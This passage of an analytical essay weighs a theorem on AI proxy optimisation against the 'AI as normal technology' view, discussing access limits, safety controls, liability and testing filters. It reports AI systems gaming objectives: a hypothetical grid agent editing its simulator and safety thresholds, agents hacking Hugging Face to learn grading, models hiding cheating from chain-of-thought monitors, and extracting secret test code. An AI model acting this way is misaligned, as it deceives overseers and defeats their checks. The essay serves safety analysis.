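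Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable, and that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from a single distribution. Under these assumptions, $\overline V$ is the average reward over all conceivable outcomes, whichever of them the agent can attain. Restricting a real system would therefore break the assumptions instead of raising $\overline V$ within the theorem. If an assistant can only bring about small variations on today's world, nearly all its attainable outcomes are tolerable, so whether an outcome is attainable is evidence about how good it is.

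The theorem assumes something very like the reach premise, so it doesn't establish that premise. It assumes that the futures a capable agent can bring about are no better, on the whole, than futures in general. This is plausible for a superintelligent agent that can rearrange the planet, but much less plausible for an agent that can edit one folder, unless it can gain access to systems outside that folder.

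The same researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, later revised their definition of catastrophe for a closely related reason. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) drops the arbitrary-goal reference value used in an early version of the March paper. They now consider it problematic because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal is likely to achieve, which depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious.

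Their new definition, from November, starts from the baseline value $V^\emptyset$, which is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. It compares this with the orthogonal value $V^\perp$, the value of a very simply described course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, where a player might spend months building a city, such a course of events could be a world of random blocks or one containing nothing but air. For a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

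$$V\le \eta V^\perp+(1-\eta)V^\emptyset.$$

In the paper's toy grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is zero, so performance is half-catastrophic at about 3.9 or below. This definition measures how bad a result is without assuming that any agent could cause it. Whether an agent could lower the value from 7.8 to 3.9 depends on its abilities and access. An agent that pressed buttons at random in Minecraft, for instance, would hardly change the world.

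### The coding agent at the electricity company

The March paper is also the source of the grid example, in which a coding agent loosens safety thresholds and edits a simulator to improve its score. In this example, the contemporary value is that of running the grid as people do today, which an agent would preserve by doing nothing.

The agent needs a good deal of access for this story to work. It has to be able to change the thresholds in the live system and edit the simulator that tests its work. Whoever reviews its changes has to accept them, perhaps because they are buried in a long and otherwise useful update. There also can't be protective equipment outside the agent's control that would still shut down an overloaded line. The theorem doesn't establish any of these conditions, because it takes the available policies and their effects as given. Marklund and colleagues build the access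 into the example, which is reasonable for an illustration.

The theorem concerns agents that already have this sort of access. If its assumptions hold, the company can't make a highly capable agent safe just by correcting the reward each time somebody finds a loophole. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they know about it, and that "no single bad outcome is inevitable", but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

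But the company could also put the simulator on a server that the agent can't write to. Unlike patching the reward, this blocks every exploit that involves tampering with the simulator, including ones nobody has thought of. It fails only if the agent can get into the server, so the remaining question is how secure the server is.

In the theorem, "catastrophic" means falling below $V^\dagger$ on the designer's own scale of value. That could be a blackout for the electricity company or the loss of the customer database for a small online shop. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so it can't establish that the harm would reach civilisation scale. That depends on what the outcomes contain and on how much of the world the agent can change.

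### Limited optimisation

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Let $P_0$ be the uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. An agent that picks from $P_0$ at random achieves $V_0$. Now let the agent shift its choices towards policies with a higher proxy reward, while paying a penalty for moving away from $P_0$. If $\hat f(\pi)$ is the expected proxy reward of policy $\pi$, its new probabilities are

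$$\hat P_\lambda(\pi)\;\propto\;P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. When $\lambda$ is zero, the agent ignores the proxy, and as $\lambda$ grows, the agent concentrates on whatever scores highest on the proxy.

The theorem holds however few bits the designer can send. As long as some starting policies might turn out better than others, some proxy within the bit limit and some positive $\lambda$ let the agent do better than $V_0$. Marklund and colleagues prove this using a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. They show that as $\lambda$ rises from zero, the true value at first improves at a rate proportional to how much the starting policies differ in true value.

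Suppose an agent chooses between two starting policies, worth 0.6 and 0.4, with equal probability. Its expected value is 0.5. Weakly optimising for a proxy that is right on average might shift the odds to 52:48, which raises the expected value to 0.504, so even a very poor proxy helps slightly. Under weak optimisation, the noise in the proxy largely averages out. A strong optimiser with a vast number of policies to choose from will instead find the ones that the proxy overrates most because of noise.

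The result shows that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but not how to find them or how large the benefit will be. Developers often do similar things already, such as keeping language models close to their pretrained versions during reinforcement learning or stopping the training early.

Limiting how strongly a system optimises is different from limiting what it can access. A company could run a full-strength optimiser in a sealed test environment, where extreme behaviour is safe if it has no effect outside. It could also connect a gently optimised model to a power grid, which is safe if the model rarely does anything extreme. A stronger optimiser is more likely to find a way out of the test environment, so an access limit that holds for a weak system may fail for a strong one, even if both have the same permissions.

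### Independent rewards and a fixed objective

The assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes plainly doesn't hold in the real world, as Marklund and colleagues recognise. Under this assumption, an agent that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about the value of any other. A future in which a single log entry arrives a second later counts as an entirely new case, although an engineer could cover a huge number of such futures by saying that the lights should stay on and nothing should overheat.

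Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a version that sorts outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but rewards are still independent across groups. The attainability factor now depends on the probability that the agent can bring about at least one outcome in the group. They argue that the factor could still be in the millions or billions, because if similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members.

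This is one extreme. At the other, the outcomes in a group might be attainable independently. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable and the group had a billion members, the chance that at least one was attainable would be about 63 percent. The attainability factor would fall from a billion to about 1.6, and the minimum in the low-baseline example would fall from 2.3 billion bits to fewer than four. Real environments are presumably somewhere in between. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work, and until that is done, it's hard to say how demanding the bound is for any real system.

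The other important assumption is that the designer fixes the objective once, before the agent learns about the environment. This is why the designer in the example with a thousand groups needs a thousand good outcomes. A designer who could wait to see which group was attainable would need only one. Marklund and colleagues accept that continuing to update the objective should help, whether the designer gives feedback while watching the agent, the agent asks about outcomes it is unsure of, or the agent learns people's preferences from the environment. But this feedback also depends on what the agent can access, because an agent that can rewrite a simulator may be able to alter the reports the designer relies on.

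It isn't clear how far this applies to current systems. Developers often train a model with reinforcement learning, stop early, and deploy it with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that comes out of modern AI development, but they point out that a frozen model isn't explicitly optimising an objective when people use it. It might still behave as if it were, and they leave open when that would be dangerous.

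## The case that slow adoption and institutional checks will limit reach

The simplest objection to the reach premise is that AI systems lack the access they would need to cause a catastrophe. A researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston raised this objection in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* in 2023, after ChatGPT had set off public worry about extinction. The researcher argued that the AI of the time couldn't plan anything as elaborate as shutting down traffic lights to free up a restaurant table, and that it "does not have autonomous access to sufficient parts of our critical infrastructure" to do that kind of damage.

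That claim was about 2023 and included no reason to expect access to stay limited. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give such a reason in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

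### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use the technology. Diffusion is the social process through which adoption grows, and it can require changes to firms, norms and laws.

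Invention has moved quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor mention some things that slow it, such as the cost of computing and researchers' tendency to cluster around popular ideas, but they say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because most of the delay comes after invention.

Innovation is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. This took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round safe, which limited how far it could go beyond the last. Organisations also rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to repeat the loop in every sector, and sometimes in every firm.

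Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows why hospitals are right to adopt complex models slowly. The case also closely resembles proxy exploitation, since the tool scored well for a reason that made it useless, but hospitals still adopted it.

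Adoption depends on people's habits. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about doctors. The AI Futures Project had cited doctors' use of ChatGPT as evidence of fast adoption. But in a 2024 American Medical Association survey cited in the guide, only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. Much of the other use was for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. These figures predate today's agents, but they show how much estimates of adoption depend on what a survey counts as use.

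The main example of slow diffusion is the electric factory. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were still "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners who switched to electricity gained little efficiency at first. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which required new buildings, new ways of organising work and different hiring and training. Industries could only discover what worked by experiment.

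This example may not support a limit on reach. The dynamos were already everywhere, but their economic benefit took 40 years to appear. A badly organised factory can still catch fire because of its wiring. Similarly, the share of working hours measures how much AI matters to the economy, but an agent that adjusts safety settings in a control room might account for hardly any of those hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from high-stakes decisions is more relevant. Their earlier review of about 50 uses of prediction tools in such decisions found that the tools still mostly rely on old statistics. They attribute the lag largely to safety, which regulators often enforce. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. This is sectoral gatekeeping, the approval, testing, licensing and liability rules that a technology must satisfy before people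 can use it in a particular sector. Even a very beneficial technology may not get through quickly. Air traffic control, according to the guide, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI adoption will stay slow in high-consequence tasks, and say governments can and must regulate new tasks of this kind as they appear. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading. But the curbs came only after automated traders had gained access to the market and the crash had happened.

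### Breaking the link between capability and power

A very capable AI system can still have little power to affect the world. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which is nearly the same as reach. They argue that people today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because they have more knowledge and better tools, although their biology has changed little.

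Narayanan and Kapoor describe the usual worry about AI in two steps, that more capability gives AI systems more power and that enough power leads to a loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they work on alignment, hoping that even an enormously powerful system won't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to stop capable systems from gaining that much power, while accepting that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

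One reason they don't rely on alignment is that whether an action is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or for phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords and the like). A developer could give the model access to more of the user's private data to help it judge, but this would break the principle of least privilege and create new risks.

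They also write in the guide that many of the limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external", so a system can't overcome them just by improving its own design. Examples include a regulator's refusal to approve a product and a physical lock at a power station, although a person or an AI system could find a way around the lock.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor accept that designers can specify objectives badly, but they mostly dispute that a system gaming its objective would have the reach to cause a catastrophe. They also have some doubts that systems would exploit badly specified objectives in practice. They expect agents built like the boat-racing agent to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real-world settings, and they think a system that takes its instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs before anyone gave it an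 important one.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem takes the available policies $\Pi$ as given, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor propose to keep the dangerous ones out of $\Pi$. But a strong optimiser might escape the limits placed on it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI systems won't be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them, so the people enforcing those limits will have comparable tools. Their reply depends partly on their prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuasion and forecasting.

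By September 2025 they were arguing in the guide that control without alignment doesn't "even seem particularly hard". It is easier to accept that the techniques exist than that a company in a hurry will use them.

### Controls for the grid agent

Narayanan and Kapoor think people focus too much on controlling AI either through alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI system, or by having a person approve every action. They expect human approval to remove most of the benefit of automation, so that either reviewers approve actions without checking them or their company loses business to a less careful competitor. The Claude Code testers who missed most of the dangerous commands were already close to approving without checking.

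They propose several controls that fall between these two, mostly borrowed from safety engineering and computer security. Marklund and colleagues' grid agent, which loosens the safety thresholds and edits the simulator that tests its code, is a useful case to try them on:

- Auditing checks a system before deployment and at intervals afterwards. An auditor could compare the grid's current thresholds with the ones its engineers originally chose.
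- Monitoring watches the system as it runs and calls in a person when something departs from expected behaviour, such as a threshold that keeps drifting upwards.
- A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, perhaps by restoring a fixed set of thresholds.
- A circuit breaker stops operations automatically when a measurement crosses a preset limit.
- Least privilege would deny the agent permission to edit the simulator, and possibly the thresholds too.
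- Reversible actions let an operator undo what the agent has done.

Some of these controls depend on others. The agent's exploit is to move the limits that trigger a shutdown, so a circuit breaker offers no protection if the agent can edit the breaker's settings. An auditor who relies on the simulator will be falsely reassured if the agent has altered it. Least privilege has to come first because it keeps the agent away from the other controls. Reversibility helps only if someone notices the changed threshold in time to restore it before it causes a blackout, which can't be undone.

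The essay also covers newer ideas from AI safety research, such as using language models to judge whether a proposed action is safe, training systems to refer decisions they are unsure about to a person, and having simple, reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. When a task requires acting faster than people can react, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole system.

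Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They recognise that firms will always be tempted to let AI handle larger tasks from start to finish, but they expect market forces to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Market forces can correct only the errors that firms can see. When the grid agent games its objective, the firm counts fewer outages, so for a while it has no financial reason to tighten control.

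### What an unsafe company stands to lose

In the simple model of competition, firms grant too much access because they ignore the losses to everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to the bottom on safety are extremely common, and give American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and early aviation as examples. In each case, companies could leave others to bear the losses from poor safety, and the races stopped once regulation made the companies bear those losses themselves. In the model's terms, regulation turns part of $E(r)$, the losses to outsiders, into $L(r)$, the losses to the firm. The firm then chooses a level of access closer to what society would want.

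Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence from AI is the self-driving car industry. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, had the best safety record and became the market leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had a worse record, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny when the essay appeared, and they left open how much its approach would hurt the company. They believe that safer companies succeeded partly because they were safer.

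Four companies are a small sample, and one of the four cases was undecided. Narayanan and Kapoor say regulation played a small but helpful part, but it seems to have mattered more than that for Cruise, since they call the loss of its licence a big part of the reason it fell behind. People could also learn from these failures because each one was small. A few crashes can show which company runs dangerous cars, but nobody could make such comparisons after a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation.

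There is a limit to what liability can do even in principle. Suppose a deployment has probability $p$ of causing harm $H$, and the firm is worth $W$. The firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most

$$p\,\min(H,W),$$

while the expected loss to society is $pH$. If the firm is worth $10 billion and the accident would cost a trillion dollars (Carlsmith's marker for high-impact damage), the firm bears at most one cent of every dollar of expected harm. The threat of lawsuits therefore works much better against car crashes than against catastrophes. Inspections and licences don't have this problem, because they can stop a deployment before it does any harm, but then the regulator has to know what to look for.

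Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge part of this. They write that a deployer might be so big and powerful that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, because "it might take down civilization with it". Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophically widespread loss of data. They regard such a concentration of power as a bigger problem than AI accidents, and recommend decentralisation. Decentralisation would help if reach depended on a company's size, but a small company whose agent can get into many other people's systems would have long reach and a small $W$, which widens the gap between private and social losses further.

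Proponents of this view concede that social media is an exception. Recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in their feeds, are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social problems. TikTok's success pushed competitors to rely more heavily on these algorithms. Market forces arguably failed to align the companies' revenues with the public good, and regulators were slow to act.

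Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They offer two explanations for why the two industries differ on safety. Investigators can usually trace a car crash to a fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about what harm social media does. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and people didn't hold carmakers responsible for safety at first.

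The harm from a system that games its objective could easily be as hard to notice and trace as the harm from social media, because the exploit makes the numbers that people check look good. Social media also shows that AI can spread very widely without review by an agency like the Food and Drug Administration. A recommendation algorithm has far less power than a system that controls a power grid, but billions of people were using social media before regulators had decided what to do about it.

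### Limits of the forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and they deliberately attach no probabilities to it. A median forecast can be right even if the danger is considerable. If ten futures were equally likely and AI caused a catastrophe in one of them, the median future would still be free of catastrophe, so someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and someone who puts it at zero could both accept the forecast.

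They exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that need a deeper analysis. For civilian AI, they compare accidents to those in nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and many turned against power stations because the harm from them is felt locally. This is a good reason to expect governments to be careful with civilian AI as long as its accidents stay local, but some failures could spread through shared software or financial markets.

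They also consider an agent that escapes from an obscure deployer and copies itself. They treat this as a form of catastrophic misalignment, which they call the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through research, so a speculative risk isn't necessarily small. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question.

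The guide adds that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" something like this breaks the pattern. He and Kapoor don't expect it to, because better technical design wouldn't remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. This is persuasive for access that institutions grant, since even a much better model would have to wait for a hospital's approval, but such a model might also be much better at breaking into the hospital's computers.

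### Attackers don't wait for diffusion

The journalist Derek Thompson questioned this part of the view in May 2026, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson (2026) thought the economic evidence so far fitted the normal technology view, since US growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent, but he asked what would follow if the view was wrong. He was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thought AI's unpredictable new abilities could justify extraordinary government action.

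Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They explain that their diffusion argument concerns AI's effects on the labour market. They don't apply it to misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They argue that safety from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

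Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before there is clear evidence of harm, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. They mainly criticize nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. If models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, as they believe, restrictions will delay the spread of powerful AI by a few months, and governments that want a longer delay will need increasingly severe controls.

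Resilience means strengthening the things that attackers target. When worms began to spread across the internet, software makers improved browsers and operating systems, tested their code automatically, issued fixes faster and paid people to report flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Automated tools for finding vulnerabilities have outperformed unaided people for years. Attackers can download them too, but defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan would extend this work to systems that are poorly defended now, including schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Against biological attacks, they suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

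They don't expect this to happen smoothly. In the internet's early years, attackers had the advantage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Resilience also requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, all of which are hard for the US federal government to secure. A president can more easily restrict a few AI companies, which also puts the burden on the firms that create the risk. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still called resilience the most neglected of the defences against AI risks.

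The May essay is about people who misuse AI, but the same reasoning applies to a system that games its objective and looks for more access. The original 2025 essay also treats defences against misuse as protection against misaligned systems. A system can break into a network even if the network's owner hasn't adopted AI and nobody outside the developer is using the system. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The agents were still being tested, so slow diffusion couldn't have kept them out.

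Slow diffusion therefore limits the access people grant to AI systems much more than the access those systems acquire on their own. If grid operators take twenty years to trust AI with their safety settings, a system that games its objective won't have permission to change those settings during that time. This could remove a large part of the risk, especially in sectors with strong regulators. But the remaining risk depends on how well operators keep intruders out, and slow institutions aren't always good at that. A hospital that needs ten years to approve a diagnostic model may also take a long time to replace old software that a capable agent could break into.

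## Whether a system that games its objective would be caught before it is trusted

If hospitals and grid operators take years to adopt AI, they can use that time to find out which systems game their objectives. This is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against catastrophic misalignment in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that organisations don't let a system make consequential decisions until it has performed reliably in less important work. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail at that stage, long before it could do serious damage.

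Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot asked to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible". A literal-minded robot might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owner would immediately shut it down and redesign it. The example responds to a thought experiment in which an AI system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes control of the world's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a system would never get that far, because it would first have to carry out many smaller tasks without failing in this way. They see this filter as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology rather than a matter of luck.

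The robot is easy to catch because shopkeepers notice theft. Suppose instead that the owner checks only the trip times in the robot's own log. A robot that edits the log would appear to get excellent results, and the owner would probably give it a more important job.

### When the test is also a proxy

An organisation tests a system to predict how it will behave later, in more important work. The test score is therefore a proxy too, and a capable system may game it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny this, and they accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They also mention products whose developers missed failures that look obvious in hindsight. For example, the developers of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot evidently didn't expect anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns, and it behaved erratically in longer conversations.

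Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of candidate systems game their objectives, and that a test catches 90 percent of those and passes every other system. Out of 1,000 candidates, 820 pass, and 20 of those (2.4 percent) game their objectives. If two more tests each catch 90 percent of the remaining systems that game their objectives, the share falls to about 0.025 percent, or one in 4,000. But if whatever let a system escape the first test also lets it escape the others, the share stays at 2.4 percent however many tests there are.

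Most real cases will be somewhere in between. Let $g$ be the share of candidates that game their objectives, $m$ the chance that one of them escapes the first test, and $q$ the chance that one which has escaped so far also escapes the next test. After $n$ tests, their share among the survivors is

$$\frac{g\,m\,q^{\,n-1}}{g\,m\,q^{\,n-1}+(1-g)}.$$

With three tests and the numbers above, a $q$ of 0.5 gives about 0.6 percent and a $q$ of 0.9 gives about 2 percent, which is hardly better than the result from a single test.

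Much of the dispute about the filter is about $q$. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to face many different checks, run by different people for different reasons, so a trick that works on one is unlikely to work on the rest. People who worry about very capable systems expect that an ability that helps a system beat one test, such as recognising when it is being tested, will help it with all of them.

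*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes experiments in which researchers trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on examples of gaming that did only minor harm. The rate of successful gaming on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28 to 78 percent. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably made the habit easier to carry over. Still, the result is partly good news for the filter, since it suggests that a system that games important tasks may also game unimportant ones.

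We learn less when a system passes a minor test than when it fails one. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, cites benchmark results showing that models which behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. In another study, Anthropic found that a model which had learned to cheat also became more deceptive in other ways. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. An organisation that started such a model on easy work and later gave it harder work would see the good behaviour first.

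### What the sepsis predictor shows

Epic's sepsis prediction tool looked accurate in internal tests but did badly in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to explain caution about deploying AI, but it could equally be an example of tests failing to catch a flawed system before hospitals used it.

Epic said its sepsis prediction tool was right 76 percent of the time, according to Tech Brew (2021). University of Michigan researchers then tested it on the records of nearly 30,000 patients and got 63 percent. The figure measures how well the tool sorts patients by risk, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so a coin toss would score 50. The tool also rarely found cases that staff had missed, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, though finding them was much of its purpose.

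*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) later suggested a reason. Patients don't get blood cultures or antibiotics until they show symptoms, so the tool's data may contain doctors' own suspicions of sepsis. A tool that repeats those suspicions will look accurate on old records but give doctors no new information.

This case illustrates a high $q$. Epic could have repeated its validation on records from ten more hospitals, but those records would also have contained antibiotic orders, so the extra tests would have made everyone more confident without catching the error. A test limited to what the hospital knew before any doctor suspected sepsis would have been much closer to independent.

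Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool before its failure became widely known. It sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned it off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Epic released a second version in November 2022. The failure was eventually caught, but mostly after hospitals had started using the tool, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires such failures to be caught before then. This doesn't seem unusual, since health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

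Complexity may not be to blame either. Narayanan and Kapoor say errors like this are hard to catch in complex models with unrestricted inputs. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a penalised regression, a fairly simple statistical method of the kind they say cautious sectors still prefer.

Independent evaluations of the tool's first version ranged from worse than chance to quite good, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients at one hospital in 2019, in which the alerts got antibiotics to patients sooner. This variation also weakens the filter, because a good result at one hospital is little evidence of how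 the tool will perform at the next.

The tool's limited reach kept the harm down. It could send an alert but couldn't order or withhold treatment, and doctors could still diagnose sepsis without it. Hospitals were cautious about what they let the tool do, but many didn't check very carefully whether it worked.

### A redesign can hide the problem

In the paperclip example, the owner redesigns the robot after it misbehaves. For a modern AI system, a redesign often means more training, and the result depends on what the training rewards. If the owner penalises the robot whenever a camera records a theft, the robot might stop stealing, or it might learn to steal only where no camera can see it.

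Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, called the chain of thought, often states openly that the model plans to cheat. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that a second model reading this text could catch reward hacking far better than one that saw only actions and outputs. This worked even when the second model was the weaker one, as when GPT-4o monitored the more capable o3-mini.

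Developers can penalise a model whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. With light training, this produced more capable and better-behaved agents. But as Rogero explains, it can also teach a model to hide its reasoning while it continues to cheat.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which accompanied Dragan and Popa's blog post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), gives figures on this effect from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks with no mention in the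 reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Someone who only counted the mentions would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half when it had probably increased. If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, since

$$\frac{0.364\times1.26}{0.112}\approx4.1.$$

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking were about as common at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the change.

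This was one small run, and nearly two thirds of the hacks still showed up in the reasoning at the end, but it shows how a filter can lose its independence. A monitor that reads the reasoning would have missed at least 11.2 percent of the hacks at the start and at least 36.4 percent at the end. Later checks that rely on the same text would tend to miss the same hacks. The developer would have reduced the number of failures on its test partly by making the test less able to detect them.

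### Models that cheat and get deployed anyway

Testers often notice when current models game their objectives, and companies release the models anyway. This differs from the worry so far, which has been that the gaming would go unnoticed.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results. In some of the long-task runs that looked successful, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. METR also said that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

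The next month, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but cheating made the model's time horizon almost impossible to measure. A time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests were, and in another it extracted secret source code that described the expected answer.

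If METR counted these attempts as failures, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours. If it counted them as successes, the figure was over 270 hours, well beyond what the tests can measure reliably. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. An organisation that looked only at the scores would have thought Sol far more capable than it had shown.

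Rogero's survey includes several other high rates of cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code. An AI auditor used by the coding company Cursor reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer. It isn't clear whether better models cheat more, since some studies in the survey find that they do and others that they don't.

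Telling a model not to cheat has had mixed results. In one set of METR tests from 2025, the share of runs with cheating was 80 percent under the original instructions, 95 percent under instructions to use only the methods the designer had probably intended, and 70 percent under instructions not to reward hack. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports better results for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems, and on 20 percent when told not to. For Opus 4.6, the same instruction lowered the rate from 45 to 37.5 percent.

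These rates exaggerate how often models cheat in everyday use, because many of the tests are very hard or impossible to pass honestly. Rogero also describes a study of real coding sessions by Transluce, an AI research organisation. It looked for models lying about whether they had succeeded or weakening the processes meant to check their work. Both were common, but only about 2 percent of the sessions contained a case that Transluce considered severe. The weakened checks are more relevant to the grid agent than the lies are, because that agent's exploit also works by disabling a check.

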